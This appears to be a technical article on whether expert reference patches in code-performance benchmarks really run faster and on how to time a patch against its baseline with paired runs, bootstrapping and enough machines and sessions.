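One step showed no gain. The seventh record had beaten the sixth only because it used a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the scripts run on. Zhao and colleagues didn't know which version the earlier records had used, so they ran all of them on the newer one, and the difference between the sixth and seventh disappeared. The original gain was probably real, but it came from PyTorch, not the script. The team left this step out, which reduced the benchmark from 20 tasks to 19.

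Their scoring formula would not have worked with it. Zhao and colleagues score an agent by the fraction of the human gain that it recovers:

fraction recovered = (baseline time − agent's time) / (baseline time − reference time)

Suppose the old record takes 300 seconds and the new one 270. An agent that gets the time down to 285 seconds has recovered half of the gain. If the new record takes 299 seconds on a rerun, the same agent has recovered 15 times the gain, and if the new record takes 300 seconds, the formula divides by zero. SWE-fficiency's Speedup Ratio would give an unremarkable number in all three cases, which makes a failed reference much easier to overlook than with a formula that subtracts the baseline.

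Several features of the competition help explain why the records held up. The workload is the same for everyone and takes minutes, while a typical SWE-Perf unit test takes a fraction of a second. Participants also submit a script because it is faster, whereas maintainers merge patches for many reasons. At least one of the gains, a new method called Muon for adjusting a model's weights during training, later proved useful for much larger models. The rerun is weak evidence about other hardware, since Zhao and colleagues used the same type of graphics processor as the competition.

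### Java patches that had already proved faster

Developers' patches also did well in a study of Java software, but the study's design guaranteed part of that result. *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (Yi, Gay and Leitner, 2025) compared developers' patches with the original code and with patches by four language models. The team screened more than 3,000 commits from 30 open-source projects and found 116 candidates. Each candidate fixed a performance problem, changed no more than three files, came with the developer's own speed benchmark, and ran faster on that benchmark when the team tested it.

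To enter the final dataset, a patch also had to pass its unit tests and show a statistically significant gain. The gain had to be consistent enough that a randomly chosen timing from the patched code was better than one from the original at least 64% of the time. This left 65 patches from four projects: the messaging system Kafka, the networking library Netty, the database engine Presto and the data-compression library RoaringBitmap.

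All 65 human patches beat the original code because the team had removed any that didn't, so the study can't show how often developers' patches work. The rejected candidates are better evidence of that. The team rejected 51 candidates, or 44%, even though the developers had cared enough about speed to provide a benchmark and the patches had looked faster at first. The paper doesn't report how many failed the unit tests and how many failed the timing.

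The measured speedups among the 65 range from about 1.05x to about 145,000x. The largest came from a Presto developer who let the program skip a slow calculation when it wasn't needed.

The choice of configuration also favours the humans in the comparison with the models. A task usually had several benchmarks, or one benchmark with several configurations, such as different input sizes. To get a single result per task, Yi and colleagues judged the models' patches on the configuration where the human patch had achieved its highest speedup.

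It makes sense to use the configuration where the human patch gains most, because that is probably the one the developer had in mind. Developers often include other benchmarks that they don't expect to improve, to check that a change does no harm elsewhere. But suppose the human patch has a speedup of 1.5 on small arrays and 0.9 on large ones, while a model's patch has a speedup of 1.2 on both. The study would use the small arrays and record a clear win for the human, even though many users would prefer the model's patch.

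Picking the best result also favors measurements that noise happened to raise. If a patch had no effect, and the measured speedups on ten configurations varied independently with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of the ten would be about 1.03 on average. An error of that size doesn't matter for a patch that makes the code 40 times as fast. It could account for a good part of a speedup of 1.05, though the significance test should have removed some such cases.

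With this advantage, the developers outperformed every combination of model and prompt that Yi and colleagues tried, and they led clearly in three of the four projects. One Netty developer achieved a 1.21x speedup by making a queue return its newest item first, since that item was more likely to still be in fast memory. DeepSeek R1 misdiagnosed the problem, and one of its patches ran at about a third of the original speed. The models date from 2025 and could not profile the code, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

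The models' wins are more convincing than their losses because the wins came on the configuration that suited the developer best. The paper reports results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on 44 tasks, with four different prompts for each model. On 15 of those tasks, at least one of the eight results is higher than the developer's. Some of the margins are only 1% or 2%, and taking the best of eight favours the models, but other margins are too large for that selection to explain. In one Kafka task, the developer split a lock into several so that threads spent less time waiting, for a speedup of 1.28. Gemini avoided taking the lock in some cases and reached 8.81.

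### Human patches that fix bugs are not especially fast

Most reference patches in coding benchmarks fix bugs, and nobody chose them for speed. In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how fast such patches run, using two benchmarks of real issues from Python projects, SWE-bench and SWE-bench-Live. Both benchmarks count a model's patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four recent models attempted the tasks: Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max.

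The unfixed code fails the test for the bug, so its runtime isn't a useful baseline. Peng, Hu and colleagues instead compared the human patch with the models' correct patches, using the test for the bug as the workload. Of 1,000 tasks, 339 had a test suitable for timing, and 262 of those had at least two different correct patches, counting the human one. The team repeated each test thousands of times or more, in five separate processes, and recorded both runtime and the number of processor instructions.

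The human patches had no general advantage. The table gives the runtime results, with averages over the 211 tasks that all four models solved.

| Model | Model's patch faster | Human patch faster | Identical patches | Model's average runtime as a share of the human patch's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 | 89 | 84 | 64 | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 108 | 75 | 57 | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81 | 89 | 82 | 99.3% |
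| Qwen 3.8 Max | 80 | 78 | 87 | 100.7% |

These differences are tiny, and many of the individual wins must be noise. Runtimes differed significantly between patches on only 91 of the 262 tasks, and chance alone would account for about 13 of those. Peng, Hu and colleagues also gave one point per task to the fastest patch, splitting it when several sources wrote the same patch. The human patches earned 18.7% of the points, less than the 20% that would be an equal share among five competitors, even though the human patch was available for every task and each model failed to solve some.

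The workload makes real differences harder to see. A test for a bug also sets up data and checks the result, and those steps take the same time whichever patch is applied. If they take up 90% of the test's running time, a patch that halves the rest shortens the run by only 5%. The team also excluded tests that read files or use the network. This method might therefore miss an advantage or disadvantage of the human patches.

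One task from astropy, a library for astronomers, shows how much a developer's knowledge of a project can matter. The bug affected a function that checks whether an installed package is recent enough. The human and DeepSeek patches cleaned up the version number before comparing it. GPT and Qwen switched to a much heavier tool for reading version numbers, and Claude fell back on that tool when the simple comparison failed. All five patches passed the test. The repeated test took 3.97 seconds with the human patch, 5.49 with Claude's, and 9.15 with GPT's and Qwen's.

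The astropy developers had deliberately removed the heavy tool in an earlier change, which cut the package's load time from 0.28 seconds to 0.16, a speedup of 1.75. In the same change they deleted the code that cleaned up version numbers, because a quick check suggested it was no longer needed. The project's tests did not cover the case that needed it, so the mistake went unnoticed and caused the bug. As a reference patch, that earlier change would have easily passed any of the timing rules above, even though it introduced a bug.

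## Why does an expert patch fail to show a gain?

An expert patch can fail to show a gain when replayed because its effect is tiny, because the workload barely uses the changed code, because a lucky timing measurement got it into the benchmark, or because something in the code's environment has changed. More than one cause can apply to the same patch, and the evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

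### Effects close to zero

Chen and colleagues compared the typical effect of each benchmark's reference patches with how much that effect varied between replays. The last column shows the typical effect divided by this variation.

| Benchmark | Median change in runtime | Variation between replays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | −54.20% | 3.81 points | 14 |
| SWE-Perf | −0.03% | 1.41 points | 0.02 |
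| SWE-fficiency | −56.04% | 2.41 points | 23 |

The typical GSO or SWE-fficiency patch more than halves the runtime, so a few percentage points of noise can't hide the gain. SWE-Perf shows the least variation, but it has almost no effect to detect. A 0.03% change in a 0.28-second test is less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The SWE-Perf row isn't directly comparable with the other two because its figures come from the benchmark's own cautious minimum-gain score, which can't go below zero. A patch scores zero if it slows a test down, has no effect, or produces a gain that is hidden by noise.

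The score can hide quite large gains. He and colleagues report that the standard deviation of their runtimes averaged 11% of the mean. With 20 timings of each version and bell-shaped noise of that size, the score is typically about five percentage points below the real gain. A patch that really saved 5% of the runtime would score zero more often than not, and a patch would need to save about 11% to have an even chance of meeting SWE-Perf's rule. The score would be closer to the real gain on machines with less timing noise.

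The floor at zero also makes the scores vary less than the timings. If a patch has no effect, the measured difference may vary by several percent between replays while the score stays at or near zero. The 1.41 points are therefore weak evidence that SWE-Perf's tests have little timing noise.

So the table exaggerates the contrast between SWE-Perf and the other benchmarks. But the conservative score can't fully explain the near-zero results, because SWE-Perf used the same score to choose its tasks. Every unit test it kept had scored above 5%, yet the typical task scored about zero in the replays.

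### Workloads that barely use the changed code

A patch can only save time that the workload spends in the code it changes. If that code takes up a share f of the runtime, and the patch makes it k times as fast, then

share of runtime saved = f × (1 − 1/k)

If a function takes 2% of the runtime, making it twice as fast saves 0.02 × (1 − 1/2), or 1%, of the total runtime. Eliminating the function's runtime would save only 2%.

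| Share of runtime in the changed code | Saved if twice as fast | Saved if ten times as fast | Most that any patch could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.8% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 81% | 90% |

GSO usually requires a speedup of at least 1.2, which means cutting the runtime by about 17%. A patch that doubles the speed of one function can meet that requirement only if the test spends at least a third of its original runtime in that function.

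Unit tests often spend much less of their time in the changed code, because they also set up data and check the result. SWE-Perf's tests must run the changed code, but a single call is enough to meet that requirement. They also run for much less time than SWE-fficiency's hand-written workloads, which average 4.47 seconds, according to Ma and colleagues.

SWE-Perf's results fit the explanation that overhead and unrelated functions dilute the measured gains. The experts' gains are larger on tests that take longer and smaller on tasks with more target functions. SWE-Perf suggests that longer programs leave more room for optimisation and that more functions make it harder, but dilution would produce the same pattern.

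The best evidence on weak workloads comes from much smaller programs. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) retested four benchmarks of short Python functions: EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury. Each task has an ordinary solution as the baseline and a reference solution that is supposed to be faster. The team ran both 30 times on the benchmark's own tests. Only 94 of the 1,538 reference solutions (6%) were significantly faster than the baseline.

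Experts didn't write all of these references. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote EffiBench's, and Mercury used fast programs that users had submitted to LeetCode, a programming practice site. People optimised the references in Enamel and EvalPerf by hand, but only 27 of those 282 (10%) were significantly faster.

Le and colleagues then had language models write up to ten heavier tests for each task that had shown no gain. They left out 99 tasks whose references, on inspection, contained no meaningful improvement. These are the results with the tests that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote:

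| Benchmarks | References | Faster on the original tests | Retested | Faster on the heavier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enamel and EvalPerf (optimised by hand) | 282 | 27 (10%) | 235 | 123 (52%) |
| EffiBench and Mercury | 1,256 | 67 (5%) | 1,110 | 200 (18%) |

Tests generated by GPT-4o gave similar results. Altogether, 150 of the 282 hand-optimised references, or 53%, beat their baseline on at least one set of tests. Only the inputs had changed, so this is strong evidence that a weak workload can hide a real improvement. It doesn't show that the improvement matters in practice, since real users may rarely need inputs that large.

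One Enamel task is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The baseline tries every group of three. The reference goes through pairs and looks up the third number in a set, which allows fast lookups. The longest list in the original tests has six numbers, so the baseline checks at most 20 groups and the reference takes at most 14 steps. With 1,000 numbers, the baseline could need about 166 million checks and the reference about half a million steps.

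On tiny inputs the better method may even be slower, because building a set takes time. Le and colleagues tested only whether the references were faster. When they compared averages across a whole benchmark, the p-values were often close to 1, which in a one-sided test suggests the references tended to be slower.

Heavier tests won't show a gain if the reference changes nothing that affects speed. Le and colleagues inspected 308 of the tasks that had shown no gain on the original tests. In 15 of them the reference was identical to the baseline, and in another 84 it differed only in ways they judged irrelevant to speed, such as renamed variables. The hand-optimised benchmarks had the same problem in 20 of the 57 tasks inspected.

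Some research also supports using unit tests. *Automated Identification of Performance Changes at Code Level* (2023) relies on the "unit test assumption" that the speed of a program's important uses is correlated with the speed of at least some of its unit tests, as long as outside factors don't dominate. It adds that researchers have to filter out tests of rare cases. *Early Detection of Performance Regressions by Bridging Local Performance Data* (2024) cites earlier studies that found unit tests to be a good substitute when a project has no performance tests. It used the existing tests of two systems, 163 in one and 628 in the other, to measure slowdowns the researchers had deliberately added.

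Those are reasonable uses, because one sensitive test among hundreds can be enough to reveal a slowdown. But a benchmark needs a test that is sensitive to the particular patch being measured. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026), which covers software for graphics processors, has separate timing commands for performance patches that come with a reproducible benchmark. It uses only correctness tests for its other performance tasks, so a patch can pass them without making anything faster.

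A long-running workload can also fail to show the improvement a patch was meant to make. Ma and colleagues describe a NumPy change that brought no improvement on larger workloads. The maintainers merged it anyway because it fixed a specific bottleneck that users had run into.

Weak workloads probably explain why so few of SWE-Perf's candidates passed its final timing. They don't explain as well why the tests that did pass later stopped showing a gain, because SWE-Perf had kept only the tests that seemed sensitive to the patch, and a test that really was sensitive should have stayed sensitive.

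### Patches that got in by luck

Suppose a project has 220,000 unit tests, about as many as xarray, and a patch affects the speed of none of them. If noise makes one test in 10,000 look fast enough to pass the first screen, about 22 will pass. This is *selection on noise*. When someone times those tests again, most of the apparent gains will disappear, because the same luck is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

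It is plausible that one in 10,000 unaffected tests would pass by chance. He and colleagues set their first threshold at a 30% gain because that is about 2.7 times their average runtime variation, and engineers commonly treat a signal two or three times the noise as real. That threshold is sensible for a single comparison, but their pipeline made an enormous number of comparisons. With bell-shaped noise at the average level of 11%, fewer than one unaffected test in 10,000 would pass. At a noise level of 20%, at least one in 100 would, so it would take only 1% of tests being that noisy to produce the one-in-10,000 rate.

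SWE-Perf requires tests to run the changed code. If a tenth of the 22 lucky tests did, about two would remain, and one is enough to send the pull request to the final timing.

Selection on noise does the most damage when few candidates are real improvements. Suppose 1,000 patches go through a check that passes 80% of real improvements and 2% of patches with no effect:

| Real improvements among 1,000 candidates | Real improvements that pass | Patches with no effect that pass | Share of passes that are false |
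|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 20 | 16 | about 20 | 55% |

SWE-Perf may have started with few real improvements, because its pipeline never checked that the issues behind its pull requests were about speed. Some of its experts may not have been trying to make the code faster. Their patches are also larger, averaging 131 edited lines in 4.3 files, compared with 49 lines in 2.2 files for SWE-fficiency. Words such as "type", "label" and "dtype" are prominent in the lines they added, and He and colleagues associate these words with type safety, error handling and clearer code. However, word counts are weak evidence of purpose, and the team assigned every patch to a type of optimisation.

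The final timing should have filtered out most of the tests that showed a gain only by chance. With 20 independent timings of each version and normally distributed noise of 11%, a patch with no effect would meet the 5% rule only about once in 1,000 attempts. Random variation between runs therefore can't explain most of SWE-Perf's failures.

Repeating a measurement only reduces errors that change from one run to the next. If something speeds up or slows down all 20 runs of one version, their average will be wrong too.

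| Source of error | What 20 repetitions in one session do |
|---|---|
| Another program briefly interrupts a run | The error averages out, or the outlier filter removes it |
| The first run is slow because files have to load | The warm-up removes most of the error |
| Another job slows the machine during all runs of one version | The error remains |
| The code of one version happens to sit in a better place in memory | The error remains until someone rebuilds or restarts the program |
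| The two versions run on different machines | The error remains |

These lasting errors can be large. *How to benchmark* (2026), a guide to performance measurement, describes two implementations that should have been equally fast but differed by perhaps 10% because of how the code was aligned in memory. To check this, the guide used 16 copies of the program with irrelevant constants added to move the code around. The timed operations involved only a handful of memory reads, so alignment would probably affect a Python unit test less. He et al. ran their experiments on two machines and don't say whether both versions of a project always ran on the same one.

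Such errors could make very small gains look substantial. Suppose many patches really save 2% of the runtime, and errors that last a whole session give the measured saving a standard deviation of five percentage points. A benchmark that admits only patches with a measured saving of at least 7% would accept about 16% of them, with an average recorded saving of 9.6%. When the accepted patches are measured again in new sessions, with new errors, their average saving falls back to 2%, which SWE-Perf's cautious score could easily reduce to zero.

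This would explain how patches with almost no effect got into SWE-Perf, but it is an inference from the published pipeline. Chen and colleagues, who found the near-zero effects, didn't test where the original gains had come from. Timing the patches again on He and colleagues' original machines could test the explanation. The gains would mostly disappear there too if they came from selection on noise, but would return if they depended on something about those machines.

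Mercury is a more direct example of the same problem. It chose its fast references partly by the runtimes recorded for past submissions. In one task, the reference only reorders some conditions and uses a slightly different keyword. Le and colleagues ran both versions 30 times, found no significant difference, and concluded that the recorded advantage was probably noise.

Selection on noise matters much less for GSO and SWE-fficiency, where most patches have effects many times larger than the noise.

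### Changed surroundings

A real improvement can also depend on conditions the replay doesn't reproduce. Some patches use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and help only on processors that support them. Others split work between threads and need spare processor cores. He et al. put 32.9% of SWE-Perf's patches in a category that covers storing results for reuse and adapting code to fast libraries such as NumPy. Stored results save time only if the workload reuses them, and the benefit of a faster library can depend on its version.

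The clearest case of a changed library affecting a result is in the NanoGPT speedrun, where a record's advantage disappeared once every script ran on the same version of PyTorch. Coding benchmarks guard against this by packaging each task and its software in a container. Ma and colleagues set the library versions by hand, because a project could install without errors and then fail its tests over a mismatched dependency. Changed library versions therefore probably explain few of the failed replays. But a container doesn't control which processor runs the code, and the replays used four types of machine.

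A change of processor rarely seems to erase a large gain, since about nine in ten patches in GSO and SWE-fficiency were faster in every replay. But a small difference between machines could determine whether a gain of one or two percent appears.

Missing data can stop a replay. GSO's test for replacing text in NumPy arrays downloads a book from Project Gutenberg, so the test would fail if the file moved, however fast the patch was. Missing data can't explain many of the failures to show a gain, because only six of the 740 tasks gave no usable result.

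## How should an expert solution and its baseline be timed against each other?

A 2% speedup from an expert's patch is hard to detect on a machine whose own speed may vary by more than that. Taking more timings only helps with errors that change from run to run. A *paired comparison* reduces many of the other errors by timing the baseline and the reference close together, under the same conditions, and analysing the difference within each pair. If the machine is 10% slower than usual while both versions run, both runtimes rise by about 10% and their ratio hardly changes.

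### The experiment, step by step

This procedure extends one that Sehgal and colleagues used, by adding a random order and repeated sessions:

1. Before timing anything, choose the workload, the number of rounds and the smallest gain that matters.
2. Build both versions with the same settings and library versions.
3. On a machine with no other work to do, start a fresh container for each version and give both the same processor cores.
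4. Run each version a few times without recording the results, as a warm-up.
5. Time the baseline, the reference and the baseline again, one at a time and in random order. This is one round.
6. Complete about ten rounds, which make up one session.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 in new sessions, at other times and on other machines.

The order of the runs matters because a machine's speed can drift. Suppose a processor heats up, so that every run takes 0.2% longer than the one before. If someone times the baseline ten times and then the reference ten times, the reference runs come ten places later on average, so a reference that doesn't change the speed looks 2% slower. Strict alternation reduces this error to 0.2%, and a random order makes it zero on average. Random order also protects against a background job that slows every second run, since under strict alternation those runs would all be of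 the same version.

The order of runs can determine whether a large change is detectable. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, describe a 2019 study of cloud machines in which a 10% slowdown was detectable only when the researchers ran both versions on the same machine in random order. *How to benchmark* warns against comparing today's timings with yesterday's because the laptop may not have been plugged in yesterday.

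Warm-up keeps one-off work, such as loading files, out of the measured time, but it doesn't always produce stable timings. Qi and colleagues cite a study of 586 Java benchmarks, many of which never reached stable timings within the warm-up their developers had set. It is therefore safer to give both versions the same warm-up than to wait for each to look stable. Warm-up is also wrong for some patches. The astropy change that shortened the package's load time would show no gain if the package had already loaded before timing started, so a patch like that needs a new process for every run.

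Fresh builds and containers deal with conditions that stay fixed while a program runs. In 2009, Todd Mytkowicz and colleagues found that a program's speed could depend on the order in which a tool had joined its compiled parts, and on the size of the block of settings that the operating system passes to it. According to Qi and colleagues, these effects could turn a measured speedup into a slowdown. The roughly 10% gap that code alignment produced in *How to benchmark* is a similar problem.

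Kalibera and Jones (2013), in *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time*, call such conditions uncontrolled variables. Nobody chose them, but they stay the same throughout the experiment and can favour one version every time. Experimenters can either fix a condition and report it, or vary it at random so that it becomes part of the measured noise. When Kalibera and Jones repeated the experiment on joining order, they confirmed the effect on the small inputs that Mytkowicz had used to save time, but found it was very small on full-size inputs. Longer workloads may therefore be less exposed to this problem.

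### The baseline against itself

The second baseline run in each round is a control. Both baseline runs use the same code, so any difference between them is noise, and the size of these differences shows how small a gain the experiment could detect. If one baseline run is consistently faster than the other, something is wrong with the set-up, and the result for the reference can't be trusted either. Even with a sound set-up, about 37 controls in a set of 740 tasks would show a difference by chance with 95% intervals.

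The control can't detect speed differences caused by where code sits in memory. Both baseline runs use the same build, so they would agree even if the reference's build happened to have a faster layout. Detecting this requires timing several builds of each version with the code moved around, as in *How to benchmark*.

### One number for each run

A run may call a fast function thousands of times, and someone has to reduce those timings to one number. Researchers disagree about whether the shortest time is a good choice. Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout (2007), in *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation*, measured five garbage collectors (the parts of a Java system that reclaim unused memory) 30 times each on the same benchmark. The SemiSpace collector's best time was clearly shorter than GenCopy's, but this was due to at least one unusually good run, and their average times were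 very close.

Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, defend using the shortest time. They argue that interruptions can only add time, so the shortest timing has the least error. They also show that even averages of 10,000 timings can drift upwards or jump between two levels from one trial to the next.

These recommendations apply to different stages of an experiment. Within one run of a short, predictable function, the shortest or median time summarizes the timings well because most of the variation comes from interruptions. But a Java system may compile the program differently at each launch, so the fastest launch may be fast only by luck. The fastest session may also be lucky, so the comparison should include every session's result.

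### Analysing the pairs

The analysis starts with the logarithm of each pair's speedup:

L = ln[T(baseline) / T(reference)]

Averaging logarithms lets equal speedups and slowdowns cancel out. If one pair has a speedup of 2 and another has 0.5, the ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests a gain. Their logarithms, 0.69 and −0.69, average to zero, which corresponds to a speedup of 1, or no change. For small gains, L is also close to the fraction of time saved, so 0.02 means about 2%.

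With n pairs, the average log speedup has this 95% interval:

average of L ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the L values. The multiplier t is 2.36 for eight pairs and falls towards 1.96 as the number of pairs grows. To convert the average and both ends of the interval back into speedups, take their exponentials.

In this invented data set, the machine's speed varies by several percent between pairs but changes little within a pair:

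| Pair | Baseline (ms) | Reference (ms) | Speedup | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 197 | 1.015 | 0.0151 |
| 2 | 212 | 206 | 1.029 | 0.0287 |
| 3 | 195 | 192 | 1.016 | 0.0155 |
| 4 | 221 | 215 | 1.028 | 0.0275 |
| 5 | 205 | 206 | 0.995 | −0.0049 |
| 6 | 190 | 186 | 1.022 | 0.0213 |
| 7 | 216 | 213 | 1.014 | 0.0140 |
| 8 | 201 | 196 | 1.026 | 0.0252 |

The average of L is 0.0178 and its standard deviation is 0.0108. The estimated speedup is therefore 1.018, with an interval from 1.009 to 1.027, so the reference is faster.

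An unpaired analysis of the same 16 timings misses this. It compares the average of the eight baseline logarithms with the average of the eight reference logarithms, so its uncertainty includes the full spread of both groups, about 5%. The estimate is still 1.018, but the interval runs from 0.96 to 1.08, about six times as wide as the paired interval on the log scale. This wider interval is consistent with a patch that slowed the code by several percent.

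The Wilcoxon signed-rank test doesn't assume bell-shaped noise. It ranks the pairs by the size of L, ignoring the sign, and checks whether gains or losses hold the higher ranks. Here the only loss, pair 5, is also the smallest difference. If the patch had no effect, each of the eight differences would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, which gives 256 equally likely patterns. Only four are at least this one-sided, counting both directions, so p is 4/256, or 0.016.

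The Mann-Whitney test, which SWE-Perf uses in its minimum-gain calculation, does not use the pairing. The baseline is slower in 37 of the 64 possible comparisons, compared with 32 expected by chance, which gives a p-value of about 0.6.

The interval is more useful than either p-value because it shows how large the gain could be. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, point out that almost any difference, however small, becomes statistically significant with enough measurements. They recommend comparing the interval with the smallest change that matters. The invented patch is a real improvement, but its whole interval lies below 1.05, so unchanged code would meet GSO's pass mark when compared with it.

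They also criticise the habit of computing a separate interval for each version and checking whether the two overlap. With 95% intervals and normally distributed noise, this check reports a difference where none exists less than 1% of the time, so it misses more real differences than its users probably realise. FormulaCode falls back on this check when it has few measurements.

### How much pairing helps

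Pairing helps only if the same disturbances affect both timings in a pair. Back-to-back runs share slow changes, such as several minutes of load from another user's job on the same hardware, but a brief interruption may affect only one of them. Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020), in *Duet Benchmarking*, therefore ran both versions at once, each on one of a cloud machine's two virtual processors. They started each pair of measurements together and calculated a ratio for each pair.

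The researchers measured the benefit of pairing by comparing programs with themselves. Their control method ran the measurements in random order and compared the averages. On cloud machines, the paired method's confidence intervals were on average 5 times narrower than the control's for a collection of Java benchmarks, and 37 times narrower for the compiled programs of SPEC CPU 2017. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of timings, so the control method would need about 25 times as many timings to make its intervals 5 times narrower.

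Bulej and colleagues then shuffled the data, so that each ratio combined two measurements taken at different times. Almost all of the improvement disappeared. When the physical server had no other work, shuffling made little difference. This is strong evidence that the improvement came from interference that both measurements shared, and it means that pairing helps little on a machine with no other work. But pairing also takes little extra effort, so it is still a sensible default.

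Running both versions at once can understate the speedup from an expert patch when the gain is large, because the slower version speeds up once the faster one finishes. Suppose the patched code takes 1 second alone and the baseline takes 2, but each runs at a third of its normal speed while the other is running. The patched code finishes after 3 seconds. By then the baseline is half done, and it finishes the rest in 1 more second. The measured speedup is 4/3, although the true speedup is 2. Bulej and colleagues consider this an extreme case, and they suggest restarting the shorter program until the longer one finishes.

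The method may also fail if the patch changes what the program mainly waits for, since a busy disk would then slow only one version. It works best for measuring small gains on shared machines. *Increasing Efficiency and Result Reliability of Continuous Benchmarking for FaaS Applications* (2024) applied it to small functions that cloud providers run on demand, and got accurate results from as few as 100 measurements. For a patch that halves the runtime, running the two versions in turn on a quiet machine is simpler and avoids the bias.

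### Sessions before runs

Pairs from the same session are not fully independent, because they share a build, a container and a machine state. Suppose four sessions of 50 pairs each give average gains of 0.2%, 2.6%, −0.6% and 1.8%, and the gains within each session have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

Treating these as 200 independent pairs gives a gain of 1.0% with an interval of ±0.3 points. That interval excludes zero, but the session averages range over more than three points. Treating each session as one observation widens the interval to ±2.3 points, which includes zero, so the experiment hasn't shown a gain.

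A *bootstrap* can handle this structure without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. It imitates repeating the experiment by drawing from the data again and again:

1. Choose four sessions at random from the four, allowing repeats.
2. Within each chosen session, choose 50 pairs at random from its 50, again allowing repeats.
3. Average the log speedups of all the chosen pairs.
4. Do this 1,000 times and sort the averages. The 25th and the 975th mark the ends of a 95% interval.

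Kalibera and Jones describe this procedure for experiments with any number of levels, always starting with the highest. Drawing the pairs first, from all sessions together, would repeat the mistake of treating the pairs as independent.

The bootstrap still needs a reasonable number of sessions. In this example, it would give an interval from about −0.2% to 2.2%, only half as wide as the one based on session averages. This is too narrow because resampling four sessions can produce only 35 different combinations, which understate how much a fifth session might differ.

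It usually pays to run more sessions with fewer pairs in each. Kalibera and Jones derive the best number of measurements per session, which for two levels is

measurements per session = √(cost of starting a session × variance within sessions / variance between sessions)

with the cost expressed as the number of measurements that would take the same time. Suppose each new session in this example costs as much time as ten pairs. The formula gives √(10 × 1.96 / 2.09), which rounds up to 4 pairs per session. In the time that four sessions of 50 pairs took, someone could run 17 sessions of 4 pairs. The expected interval would shrink from ±2.3 points to about ±0.8, with only a third as many pairs.

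### How many pairs are enough?

For independent pairs, a rough estimate of the number needed is

n = (1.96 × s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the gain from pair to pair and d is the gain to detect, both in percentage points. This is the number at which the 95% interval extends d points either side of the estimate.

With s at 1.4 points, a 1% gain needs (1.96 × 1.4 / 1)², or about 8 pairs. A 0.1% gain needs about 750, because a gain ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many pairs. The 1.4 is close to the variation Chen and colleagues found between replays of SWE-Perf, and that variation probably understates the timing noise.

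The formula gives a minimum. If the true gain is exactly d, about half of all experiments of this size will overestimate it and find it significant, and the other half will miss it. An 80% chance of success takes about twice as many pairs:

| Gain to detect | Pairs from the formula | Pairs for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 16 |
| 0.5% | 31 | 62 |
| 0.2% | 189 | 385 |
| 0.1% | 753 | 1,537 |

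Very small samples also need a larger multiplier than 1.96, which raises the 8 to about 11.

The value of s depends heavily on the machine. Reichelt, Jung and van Hoorn (2024), in *Overhead Measurement Noise in Different Runtime Environments*, ran the same Java benchmark in five environments and calculated the smallest change that an unpaired comparison could reliably detect with ten launches. In the main configuration, this was 1.9% on a recent desktop computer, 4.4% on GitHub's shared cloud machines, 5.6% on an old dedicated server and 9.2% on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. A rented shared machine was therefore not always worse than a dedicated one. These thresholds are stricter than the ones in the table because they allow at most a 1% chance each of a false alarm and of a missed change.

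A handful of pairs would be enough for the typical reference patch in GSO or SWE-fficiency, which more than halves the runtime. Detecting SWE-Perf's typical measured effect of 0.03% would take more than 8,000 pairs. Errors that last a whole session could easily be larger than that effect, so even 8,000 pairs from one session wouldn't show whether the patch is faster.

### Why more runs cannot replace more machines

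Pairing removes differences in overall machine speed, but not differences in how much each machine benefits from the patch. For example, one processor may have enough fast memory to hold the data that a patch rearranges, while another does not. This variation is part of the uncertainty about whether the patch helps on machines in general.

Ignoring sessions for simplicity, the variance of the average gain is

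variance = (variance between machines / number of machines) + (variance within machines / total number of pairs)

More runs on the same machine reduce the error from run-to-run variation but not the error from differences between machines. Suppose the true gain varies between machines with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the gain measured from each pair of runs on the same machine varies with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With 10,000 pairs on one machine, the standard error is about 1 point. With ten pairs on each of four machines, only 40 in total, it is about 0.55 points.

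The experimenter with one machine would also have no warning of this. The interval calculated from those 10,000 pairs would be about ±0.03 points, because the data include no variation between machines. The result would be accurate for that machine but would not establish anything about others.

### How SWE-Opt measures expert patches

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 102 expert optimisations from pandas, xarray and scikit-learn, applies several of these ideas. It runs each workload in several fresh containers and separates the noise within a container, such as interruptions by other programs, from the noise between containers, such as differences in memory layout.

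Inside a container, the warm-up lasts 5 to 12 calls, ending early if the standard deviation of the last four runtimes falls below 8% of their average. Each recorded measurement is the median of at least five calls. The system takes at least five measurements and stops when the 90% interval is no wider than 10% of the average, or after 12 measurements or 30 seconds.

Sarıkayak and colleagues calculate four interval widths, one within containers and one between containers for both the old and the new code. They count a change in runtime as real only if it is at least twice the widest of the four. If the widest is 5%, the change must be at least 10%. Unlike SWE-fficiency's rule, this one becomes easier to pass with more measurements, because the intervals narrow.

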